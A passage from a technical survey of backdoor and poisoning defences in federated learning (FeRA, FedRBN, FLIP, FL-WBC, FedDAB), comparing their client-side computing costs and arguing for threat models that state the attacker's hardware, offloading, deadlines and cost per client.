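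With ten clients per round on CIFAR-10, FeRA took about 6.4 seconds, or about 23% of the total round time. The whole round therefore lasted about 28 seconds, roughly 30% longer than it would have without FeRA. In a 180-second round with phones, the same 6.4 seconds would add less than 4%. FeRA takes longer with more clients because the server compares every pair of updates, and the number of pairs grows from 45 with ten clients to 4,950 with 100.

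FeRA can defend effectively without giving clients any of the defensive work. Against A3FL on CIFAR-10, with data spread unevenly across clients, it cut the attack success rate from 92.5% to 1.3%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.3%. An attack designed to evade FeRA succeeded 10.9% of the time.

Benign clients can lose influence under FeRA. One of its filters flags clients that rank in the lower half on two measures and in the top 40% on a third. If the three measures were unrelated, about 10% of clients would meet all three conditions even with no attackers.

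*SPFL* (2023) gives a reason for moving defences to the clients. Server-side methods generally assume an honest server that can see each client's update, so they are hard to combine with secure aggregation. FeRA has the same limitation.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for inputs that someone has deliberately altered. At each step, the client looks for a small change to its images that raises the model's error, then trains the model to classify the altered images correctly:

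$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The client approximates the inner maximum with *k* gradient steps on the images, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. Training on the altered images takes one more pair of passes, so each training step takes about *k* + 1 times as long as a normal one. With *k* = 7, the phone in the earlier deadline example would need 480 seconds instead of 60, but it has only 140 seconds for computation.

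Adversarial training defends against attackers who alter the inputs to a finished model, but it does not stop poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model itself. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021) make this distinction in *Federated Robustness Propagation* and say that their method for sharing the benefits of adversarial training can be combined with robust aggregation.

The two problems overlap when an optimised trigger exploits a weakness that the model already has. Adversarial training might remove some of these weaknesses, but Hong and colleagues train against changes of at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, spread over the whole image. Such changes resemble IBA's faint triggers more than a bright patch in the corner, so this training may do little against patches.

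### Sharing robustness with weak clients

Hong and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 10 times as much computation as normal training, and they consider it unrealistic to require this of every client. In their method, FedRBN, only well-equipped clients train adversarially, and the others receive part of the result.

FedRBN uses batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network according to their mean and variance. Altered images produce different means and variances from clean ones, so each model keeps two sets. A weak client can compute the clean set but not the adversarial one. The server estimates the missing means for client *k* from the well-equipped clients, *S*. In simplified form,

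$$\hat\mu_k = \sum_{j\in S} \alpha_j\,\mu_j ,$$

and it estimates the variances in the same way. The weight $\alpha_j$ is larger if client *j*'s clean statistics resemble client *k*'s. The weak client then runs its clean images through the network with each set of statistics and trains on both results, which doubles its work.

The main tests used 50 clients with handwritten, printed and photographed digits from five sources. When 20% of the clients trained adversarially, the FedRBN models classified 55.8% of altered test images correctly, compared with 42.6% for plain averaging. When every client trained adversarially, FedRBN reached 62.0%. On DomainNet, a harder set of larger images, FedRBN reached 28.1% with 20% of the clients training adversarially and 35.7% with all of them. On both datasets, its accuracy on clean images was slightly higher when only 20% trained adversarially.

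The operation counts on DomainNet imply that a well-equipped client did eight times the normal work and a weak client twice. With 20% of clients in the first group, the average was

$$0.2 \times 8 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.2$$

times the normal work, or 40% of the cost of adversarial training for everyone. Hong and colleagues claim less than 33%. That figure fits a version in which weak clients skip the extra work, but it was also less robust, at 51.0% on the digits.

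Concentrating the work on strong clients, as FedRBN does, also did better than giving every client a method that needs less computation. "Free" adversarial training saves computation by using each gradient calculation to update both the image and the model. With about the same total computation, it reached 47.1% accuracy on altered digits and 63.6% on clean ones, compared with 56.1% and 86.2% for FedRBN.

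An attacker with powerful hardware could join the well-equipped clients that train adversarially. If five of 100 clients are malicious and only 20 train adversarially, including those five, the attacker could supply a quarter of the adversarial statistics. Its influence on one weak client could be greater, because the weights strongly favour close matches. A 0.05 difference in similarity changes a weight by a factor of about 150. Hong and colleagues rely on robust aggregation to handle malicious clients, so this risk is inferred from the design.

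### Reconstructing the attacker's trigger

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, use a similar kind of training against backdoors. A benign client doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so it searches for a small patch that would make the shared model choose a particular class $y_t$. It looks for a mask *m*, which determines where the patch goes, and a pattern $\delta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_w((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta),\,y_t\big) + \alpha\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

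The first term makes the patch effective and the second keeps it small. The client puts the patch on its own images, keeps their correct labels and trains on them alongside its normal data. The model should then stop responding to similar triggers. After training, the system also rejects any input that the model classifies with low confidence.

The search takes the same kind of computation as the attacker's trigger optimisation, but every benign client has to run its own search, whereas malicious clients can share one trigger.

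With ten classes, there are 90 pairs of source and target classes. To reduce computation, FLIP first searches for one trigger per target class, then concentrates on the most promising pairs. If each of the ten initial searches takes 100 steps, this warm-up takes 1,000 steps, or about an hour on the example phone. In a later round, one 100-step search and training on equal numbers of clean and patched images would take 8.25 times the normal computation, or 495 seconds. Both times depend on the assumed number of steps.

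Replacing the search with random patches gave no protection in a CIFAR-10 test in which each attacker took part in only one round. The backdoor succeeded about 81% of the time with random patches and 80.5% without a defence. FLIP reduced the success rate to 7.8%, and training against the attacker's actual trigger reduced it to 2.6%.

The next table shows attack success rates when four of the ten clients in every round were malicious. The middle column gives the rates when clients do no extra training but low-confidence inputs are still rejected.

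| Dataset | No defence | Rejection only | Full FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 51.8% | 1.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0% | 98.5% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 83.1% | 22.9% |

The clients' work therefore provides most of the protection. It also has a cost in accuracy, which fell from 77.8% to 71.3% on CIFAR-10.

In these tests, either all six benign clients did the extra training or none did. If only two had fast enough hardware, the protection would presumably be weaker. In the paper's linear analysis, the defence shifts the shared model by the gradients that benign clients compute on patched images. With two equal contributors instead of six, that shift would be a third as large, though its effect on the attack success rate may not shrink in proportion.

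The extra work is not always worthwhile. Against attackers who took part only once, the trimmed mean cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 5.8% without adding work for clients, and ordinary accuracy was higher than with FLIP (80.0% compared with 73.4%). It failed against attackers who took part in every round, whose backdoor still worked 91.8% of the time. FLIP was tested on fixed patches, so its success against optimised triggers that cover the whole image remains uncertain.

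### Cheaper changes to local training

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, propose a client-side defence that takes much less computation. It is meant for attacks that have already got past the server. Let $a_t$ be the change that an attack has made to the shared model's parameters by round *t*. If *K* equally weighted clients then train without further attacks, the remaining change is approximately

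$$a_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\prod_i \big(I-\eta H_{k,i}\big)\Big]a_{t-1},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, *I* is the identity matrix and the product runs over client *k*'s training steps. $H_{k,i}$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the client's gradient changes when the parameters change. If $H_{k,i}\,a_{t-1}$ is zero for every client and step, benign training does nothing to correct the attack, and its effect persists. In FL-WBC, the client therefore adds random noise to parameters whose gradients have barely changed between two steps.

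Sun and colleagues state that the only overhead is storing two earlier copies of the parameters. For a model with 10 million parameters, that takes 80 megabytes. But the client also has to generate and compare random numbers. If this takes 20 operations per parameter at each step, it adds about 5% to the work of training on a batch of 64 examples, and the phone finishes in about 63 seconds.

In tests of FL-WBC, half the clients were malicious in about one round in ten, and the attackers wanted the model to misclassify chosen images. FL-WBC removed the attack's effect within one round when data was evenly distributed and within five when it was uneven, and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 5%. When the attackers targeted a single image, neither the median nor the trimmed mean removed the effect within ten rounds. All benign clients used the defence in these tests. Since the formula averages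 over clients, any that left out the noise would help to preserve the attack's effect, but few devices would need to leave it out because adding it takes little computation.

*LeadFL* (Zhu, Roos and Chen, 2023) also acts on the Hessian, but does so by adding a penalty to the local training objective. It combines this penalty with server-side defences, and reports that attackers can evade those defences by sharply varying the number of malicious clients between rounds. A full Hessian for 10 million parameters would have $10^{14}$ entries, so the client has to approximate it, and the extra time depends on the approximation used.

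*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) introduced FedDAB, a defence that divides the work between clients and server. Each benign client adds a term to its training objective that pulls its model's internal representation of an image towards the shared model's and away from its own previous model's. This is meant to make benign updates more alike. The server then checks each update's overall direction and the signs of its largest changes, and excludes updates that look abnormal.

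For each image, a FedDAB client runs two older models forward as well as training the current one. If a backward pass again counts as two forward passes, this raises the computation per training step from the equivalent of three forward passes to five. The older models don't change during the round, so a client that goes through its data twice can store their outputs the first time and reuse them the second, which reduces the increase from two thirds to one third. By this estimate, training on the phone would take 80 seconds with stored outputs and 100 seconds without.

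### The same phone under each defence

The table applies these costs to the phone that normally trains in 60 seconds and has 140 seconds available.

| Defence | Multiple of normal client work | Time on the phone | Where the multiple comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeRA | 1 | 60 s | All extra work is on the server |
| FL-WBC | about 1.05 | 63 s | Estimate from its steps |
| FedDAB | 1.3 to 1.7 | 80–100 s | Estimate from its forward passes |
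| FedRBN, weak client | 2 | 120 s | Operation counts |
| Adversarial training, *k* = 7 | 8 | 480 s | Operation counts |
| FLIP, one search per round | 8.25 | 495 s | Estimate assuming 100 search steps |

The phone could finish the first four in time but not the last two. None of the times come from a real phone.

### What happens to clients that can't finish

If the server requires a defence that a phone can't finish before the round deadline, the model isn't trained on that phone's data. Hong and colleagues warn that differences in hardware may push many weak clients out of federated learning, but they present this as a reason for their method and do not measure how many would leave.

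Excluding benign clients with weak hardware also raises the attacker's share of the remaining clients, as a short deadline does. If 10% of clients are malicious and a required defence excludes 40.6% of the benign ones (the share of bottom-tier phones in Zanella and colleagues' countrywide catalogue), the attacker's share rises to 15.8%, because its own clients can skip the defence. The defence helps only if it reduces the attack's damage by more than this larger share increases it.

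The model may also work less well for people with old phones if their data differ from everyone else's. A keyboard model trained only on recent phones, for example, might learn less about the language of people who can't afford them.

Making the defence optional would keep weak clients in training. With FLIP, they would still get whatever protection the stronger clients provide, because all clients share the same model. FedDAB's extra term exists to make benign updates easier to recognise, so a benign client that leaves it out may send a less typical update, which the server could mistake for a malicious one.

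A server could also give weak clients a lighter version of adversarial training. In 140 seconds, the phone could train with one inner step, which takes 120 seconds, but not with two, which takes 180. One step finds weaker alterations than seven, so the model would probably be less robust.

Benign clients are less free than attackers to move their work to other machines. A benign client that trained on a rented processor would send its private data to another company's machine, which federated learning is meant to avoid. A hospital may have a faster computer of its own, but many phone owners do not.

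## How threat models should state unequal resources

A threat model is the list of assumptions about what an attacker can do and know. Threat models for federated learning usually include how many clients the attacker controls and what it knows, but often leave out how much it can compute. They should also include this, because a hospital insider and a criminal with a rented data-centre processor can run the same attack on very different hardware, and published results often leave unclear which of them the researchers had in mind.

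### What published threat models assume

In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, the attacker controls 10% of the clients and can change their learning rate, number of passes and training objective. Dao and colleagues don't specify the attacker's hardware in their threat model. They keep the models small (under 20 million parameters) because clients in federated learning have limited resources, but this reduces the computation for everyone and doesn't limit the attacker's resources.

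The figure of 10% also describes attackers of very different sizes. It means ten clients in the CIFAR-10 tests, 355 in the FEMNIST tests, and about 66,000 on Sentiment140, a set of social-media posts by 660,120 users.

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, assume a much stronger attacker. It controls up to eight of 20 clients, knows the server's rule and settings, and sees every benign update before it sends its own. They borrow this approach from cryptography, reasoning that a defence that withstands a nearly all-knowing attacker will also withstand weaker ones. They set no limit on the attacker's computation.

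Their attack on Krum shows how such an attacker uses its knowledge. It mixes the update it would like to send, $w_m$, with the average benign update, $w_b$:

$$w' = \alpha\, w_m + (1-\alpha)\, w_b .$$

The attacker runs Krum on its own machine to find the largest $\alpha$ that Krum still accepts, using a binary search of at most ten trials. With one malicious client out of 20, the backdoor succeeded 97.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. One client was also enough against norm clipping (90.5%), and the attack needed no more than four against any of the seven defences tested.

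Fenaux and colleagues then combine two kinds of defence. A rule such as Krum stops updates that deviate strongly from the benign ones, and fine-tuning the model on 2,000 clean images removes backdoors that deviate only slightly. If the first works above a deviation of $\delta_1$ and the second below $\delta_2$, the attacker can succeed only in the gap between them:

$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1 .$$

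Their three best combinations withstood every attack they tried. However, experiments limit an attacker's computation even when the threat model does not, as the ten trials against Krum show. Studies of this kind should therefore report how much computation their attacks used, even if the threat model allows any amount.

A threat model that gives the attacker full information also assumes it has enough time, because the attacker can't finish its update until the last benign one has arrived. If that happens 150 seconds into a 180-second round, an attacker using a phone that needs 32 seconds to upload a model will miss the deadline.

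At the other extreme, Qin and colleagues present an attack that needs only one malicious client and little knowledge. They describe the conditions as "low-resource" and the extra optimisation as minimal, but computing the trigger takes about a minute per round even on a desktop graphics card, which is a lot of computation for a phone.

| Threat model | Clients controlled | Knowledge of benign updates | Attacker's computation |
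|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues | 10% | None | Not mentioned |
| Fenaux and colleagues | Up to 8 of 20 | Complete, in every round | Not mentioned |
| Qin and colleagues | 1 of 100 | None, simulated instead | Described as low |
| Pang and colleagues | 12 of 60 | Estimated from an old model | Faster than any benign client |

Only Pang and colleagues, whose attack on semi-asynchronous training depends on speed, compare the attacker's hardware with that of benign clients. Lian and colleagues set a budget for the attacker, but it does not include computation.

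### The case for realistic limits

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that most research on poisoning assumes attackers who could hardly exist. Attacks in the literature typically require control of up to 25% of clients. Google's keyboard, Gboard, had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control up to 250 million phones.

"Back to the Drawing Board" considers two kinds of attacker practical. The first changes the training data on a device once, before training begins, without breaking into the device or seeing the model. The paper estimates that this attacker could reach at most about 0.1% of clients. The second breaks into the device, sees the model whenever the server selects that client, and can send any update. This takes much more access, so the paper puts the limit at about 0.01%. Both limits come from surveys and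 discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised devices.

Their reasons are mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and remove their security restrictions, pay for access to a large undetected botnet, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware software and SafetyNet, Android's device-checking service at the time, and might also need skilled engineers to keep updating the attack code for an app that changes often. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a team could make money more directly, such as through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach more than 10% of clients would probably also control the server, which most threat models rule out.

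At $25 per phone, 0.01% of Gboard's installations would cost $2.5 million. But the cost depends on the number of phones, not the percentage. In a federation of 34,000 phones, 0.01% is three or four phones, and an attacker with $2.5 million could outnumber the benign clients almost three to one. The limits therefore make sense for very large services, but a small service would need its own estimate.

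#### What the tests found

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. The table shows accuracy when the server used a plain average.

| Dataset | Clients | Selected per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
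| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its detailed results give different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.

The losses are small mainly because the server rarely selects a malicious client. FEMNIST training lasted 500 rounds, so an attacker with 0.01% of the clients would expect to send

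$$500 \times 50 \times 0.0001 = 2.5$$

updates in total. The expected number is also 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 on Purchase.

A single malicious update could still ruin the model, because the attackers multiply their updates by as much as $10^{20}$ and a plain average doesn't limit the size of an update. The effect on the reported accuracy is small because Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy that the model reaches in any round. If an attacker destroys the model in round 300, the reported accuracy is still the best from the first 299 rounds. This measure is reasonable if the operator saves earlier versions of the model and notices the damage, but it doesn't show whether the model was still accurate when training ended.

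The result also depends on how many clients the server selects each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that real systems may select up to 5,000. At that size, if 0.01% of clients are malicious, the chance of selecting at least one in the first five rounds is about 92%, so a plain average could fail almost immediately.

The case is much stronger for servers that use some protection. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the attacks lowered accuracy by at most 1 point at the realistic percentages of malicious clients, and by less than 1 point in most tests even when 1% of clients were malicious. Norm clipping did about as well as the other two rules with less computation, hardly more than a plain average takes. In a test with 5,000 rounds and 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm clipping and did not fall with the other two rules.

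None of this shows that backdoors are harmless. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple relabelling can plant a backdoor despite strong defences, although it fails as an untargeted attack. Their limits on how many clients an attacker can control apply equally to backdoor attacks, but their measurements of damage do not.

#### Where computation comes in

Shejwalkar and colleagues cite weak hardware as a reason data poisoning has limits. A phone can process only a limited number of examples in a short round, so they allow each malicious client at most 100 times as much data as an average benign client.

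That allowance is generous, because with 100 times as much data, the phone in the earlier deadline example would train for 100 minutes. It could finish on time with at most 2.3 times its usual data. An attacker who hasn't broken into the phone can't move the training elsewhere, because the phone's own software runs it. A round deadline therefore gives a server some of the protection of a cap on each client's dataset, which Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend.

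In cross-silo learning, they expect organisations to have ample hardware, and they regard contracts, professionally maintained software and the risk of prosecution as the main protection. In their tests with 50 organisations, data poisoning by the organisations' users, such as bank customers, had no effect even with plain averaging. They didn't test model poisoning there because they consider it impractical. But an insider wouldn't have to break into the organisation, which is one of the obstacles they describe.

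### A test with uneven clients

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the same criticism to backdoors. Of the 14 platforms they list for running or simulating federated learning, 11 have no stated protection against poisoning. They therefore test attacks against plain weighted averaging, using their own software, TFLlib.

The tests use 100 clients, and the server selects ten at random each round. Between 1% and 10% of the clients are malicious, and the malicious clients can't see benign updates. Each client normally makes five passes over its data. The six datasets cover photographs, handwriting, news articles, film reviews, shopping records and hospital records. Training lasts 2,000 rounds on the image datasets and 500 on the others.

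Chen and colleagues compare an "ideal" setting with a "practical" one, in which clients hold different mixes of data, slower devices make fewer training passes, and devices with poor connections are more likely to lose their updates. They average the attack success rate over the last 10% of rounds, rather than reporting only the final round, and also report how much it varies and how accurate the model remains on ordinary inputs.

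In the ideal setting, several attacks came close to complete success on many datasets. In the practical one, the results depended much more on the attack and the data:

- On the hospital records, a backdoor that uses rare inputs as its trigger worked consistently, while the distributed attack, scaled updates and Neurotoxin did much worse.
- On the shopping records, the distributed attack reached a high success rate at one percentage of malicious clients and did worse at others. Ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, so an operator would probably have noticed.
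- On CIFAR-10 and both text datasets, several attacks still worked well.

Adding malicious clients didn't always help the attacker in the practical setting. Lian and colleagues found a gain in every case they measured, but they compared one attacker with four or more and did not model slow or unreliable devices.

Chen and colleagues conclude that tests under ideal conditions substantially overstate the risk, and attribute this partly to attackers who don't take part in every round. But the two settings they define differ in data, device speed and connections all at once, so the results can't show how much slow devices contributed.

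Because extra computation delays a malicious client's upload, they list it among the assumptions that researchers overlook. But they don't give the settings for each attack's optimisation, so a reader can't work out how much computation an attack such as A3FL used or whether it would have met a deadline.

Two of their calculations illustrate how strongly random selection limits an attacker. By their count, an attacker would need 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance that at least four of the ten selected are malicious. The exact number is 69, since a server doesn't select the same client twice in a round. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.001%. That is correct for one particular client, but an attacker with ten clients has about a 13% chance of having at least one selected in each of the five rounds. The 0.001% figure therefore greatly understates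 the chance for an attacker whose clients can take turns.

### The case for assuming plenty of computation

Realistic limits on clients don't settle how much computation to allow. Applied to computation, the worst-case reasoning of Fenaux and colleagues would run as follows:

1. Anyone can rent computation.
2. A malicious client can have another machine compute its update.
3. The server can't tell which machine did the work.
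4. Therefore, a defence must not rely on attackers lacking computation.

The first premise is hard to dispute, because an attacker who can afford the clients can almost certainly afford the computation too. At the B200 prices quoted earlier, an hour on a data-centre accelerator costs about $8, a third of the price of a $25 phone. The $2.5 million needed for 0.01% of Gboard's phones would rent about 36 of these accelerators for a year. A shortage of accelerators is also unlikely to stop the attacker, because optimising a backdoor trigger for one phone takes only a fraction of an accelerator.

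#### Whether the work can leave the device

The second premise holds, with some exceptions, for attackers who have broken into the device. Keeping data on the device doesn't change this, because an attacker can ignore the privacy rules that bind benign clients.

Deadlines are a more serious obstacle. In the earlier example, offloading let a phone run A3FL in time, but not on a slow connection, where transfers took up nearly the whole round. The premise is therefore true for many phones but not all, and an attacker with a botnet can't choose its victims' connections.

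Attackers who can only change a device's data can't speed up its training, because the device does the training itself. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, these attackers also can't see the shared model during training, because the device uses a different model for its predictions. They can rent a processor and prepare poisoned data with their own model, but one such attack that Shejwalkar and colleagues tested worked less well when that model's structure differed from the shared model's.

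By these estimates, a phone attacker can reach either 0.1% of clients, using each client's own hardware, or 0.01%, using any hardware it can rent. A threat model that assumes 0.1% of clients and unlimited computation for each would describe neither case.

#### Whether the server can tell

Timing does not help the server much with the third premise, because slow benign clients are common and a fast attacker can delay its update.

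Device attestation could help more, but only if it verifies the training program as well as the phone. An attacker would then have to break the attestation before offloading the training.

Few platforms seem ready for the stronger check. Of the 14 that Chen and colleagues list, only Huawei's MindSpore Federated offers trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can be used to verify the program running in them. The list classes these as a privacy feature, not as a defense against poisoning. The third premise is therefore a sensible assumption for most servers.

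#### How far the conclusion goes

If a defence works only because an attack takes 20 minutes on a phone, an attacker with an $8-an-hour machine may get past it. A threat model can reasonably assume attackers have less computing power if the server uses attested training and a strict deadline, but it should then name those protections so that readers know what the defence depends on.

The argument does not justify assuming that an attacker has unlimited clients or complete knowledge of benign updates. Computation is cheap, and an attacker can reuse the same processor for every client. But each additional phone costs money, and seeing benign updates in time to use them would probably require access to the server or to many other clients. If a threat model overstates the attacker's clients or knowledge, operators may choose defences that exclude benign clients with weak hardware.

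Shejwalkar and colleagues could still object that attackers need skilled people to use even cheap computation, and that those people have more profitable crimes available. This is a good reason to expect few attacks on a phone keyboard, but it's less convincing when the attacker wants to sabotage a competitor, a motive the group considers plausible.

The comparison with cryptography also supports stating a limit on the attacker's resources. Cryptographers usually assume the attacker knows the whole algorithm, but they specify how much computation breaking the scheme would take. A threat model for federated learning could do the same.

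### A form for stating resources

Lian and colleagues end their study with a reporting checklist that includes the number of attackers, how often they actually took part, the poisoned samples and aggregation weight, and the number of malicious updates the server accepted. The form below keeps some of these items and adds the missing resources. The items marked "new" are proposals and don't come from the studies discussed here.

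| Item | What to state | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware per malicious client | Speed and memory, relative to a typical benign client | New |
| Offloading | Whether another machine may compute the update, and what prevents it if not | New |
| Time per round | The deadline, communication time and the attack's computing time, with any work done before training listed separately | New, though Dao and colleagues' software can record clients' time and resources |
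| Accepted updates | Malicious updates submitted and accepted, and their weight | Lian and colleagues |
| Identities and their cost | The number of clients controlled, and the price or risk of adding one | Number from Lian and colleagues; cost entry new, based on the reasoning of Shejwalkar and colleagues |
| Attack success at equal budgets | Success with the same number of updates, and with the same computation | Equal updates from Lian and colleagues; equal computation new |

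The next table fills in the form for two invented cases. In the first, a keyboard app trains on a million phones, with 1,000 equally weighted clients in each of 1,000 rounds, and the server clips large updates. The attacker buys 100 phones and rents a processor. In the second, five hospitals train together for 200 rounds and the server uses Krum. The attacker is an insider at one of the hospitals. Both attackers use A3FL with 100 trigger steps, as in the earlier examples.

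| Item | Phone keyboard | Five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware per malicious client | A rented processor 50 times as fast as a typical phone, shared by all 100 clients | The same as at the other hospitals |
| Offloading | Allowed: the server checks that phones are genuine but not where they train | Not allowed: the insider uses only the hospital's machines |
| Time per round | 180-second deadline; 104 seconds with offloading, 1,225 without | 30-minute deadline; normal training takes 10 minutes and the attack 29 |
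| Accepted updates | About 100 submitted and accepted after clipping, or 0.01% of the total weight | 200 submitted; the study has to count how often Krum chooses them |
| Identities and their cost | 100 phones at $25, or $2,500 | One hospital; a second would need another insider willing to risk prosecution |
| Attack success at equal budgets | To be measured | To be measured |

In the keyboard case, the phones cost more than the computation. Training lasts 50 hours, so running even a B200 throughout would cost only about $400. The attacker is limited mainly by its tiny share of the weight. Dao and colleagues' success rates come from attackers with 10% of the clients, 1,000 times this attacker's share, so they are very weak evidence about this case. To reach 10%, the attacker would have to add about 111,000 phones, at a cost of $2.8 million.

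The hospital insider controls 20% of the clients without buying anything, but has almost no time to spare. Krum's proof allows at most one malicious client in five, so its guarantee would no longer apply if a second hospital joined the attack, however slow the machines were.

#### Filling in the last line

To measure attack success at equal budgets, researchers could compare three attacks:

- a fixed trigger with ordinary training
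- a fixed trigger with as much computation as the optimised attack
- the optimised attack itself

The second is necessary because extra training can strengthen even a fixed trigger, as it did in the preparatory runs by Lian and colleagues. The hospital's A3FL attack takes 2.9 times the normal work, so a fair comparison is a fixed-trigger attack with about six training passes instead of two. On the phones, the attack takes 19.75 times the normal work, so the fixed-trigger attack would need about 40 passes.

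All three should submit the same number of updates. Researchers can't also fix in advance how many the server accepts, because an attack may use its computation to get more updates accepted. They should report the number accepted among their results.

Averaging the attack's success rate over the last 10% of rounds, as Chen and colleagues do, prevents one lucky round from deciding the result. Researchers should also subtract the trigger's success rate on a clean model and measure how much of the attack's success remains after a period without attacks. Lian and colleagues found that 12 of the 19 studies they reviewed included no such period.

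A further comparison would isolate the effect of the faster hardware. In the keyboard case, a phone working alone has time for about seven A3FL trigger steps before the deadline, while the rented processor can complete all 100. If researchers run the attack both ways with the same 100 phones, the same updates and the same weight, the difference in success is the gain from renting the processor.
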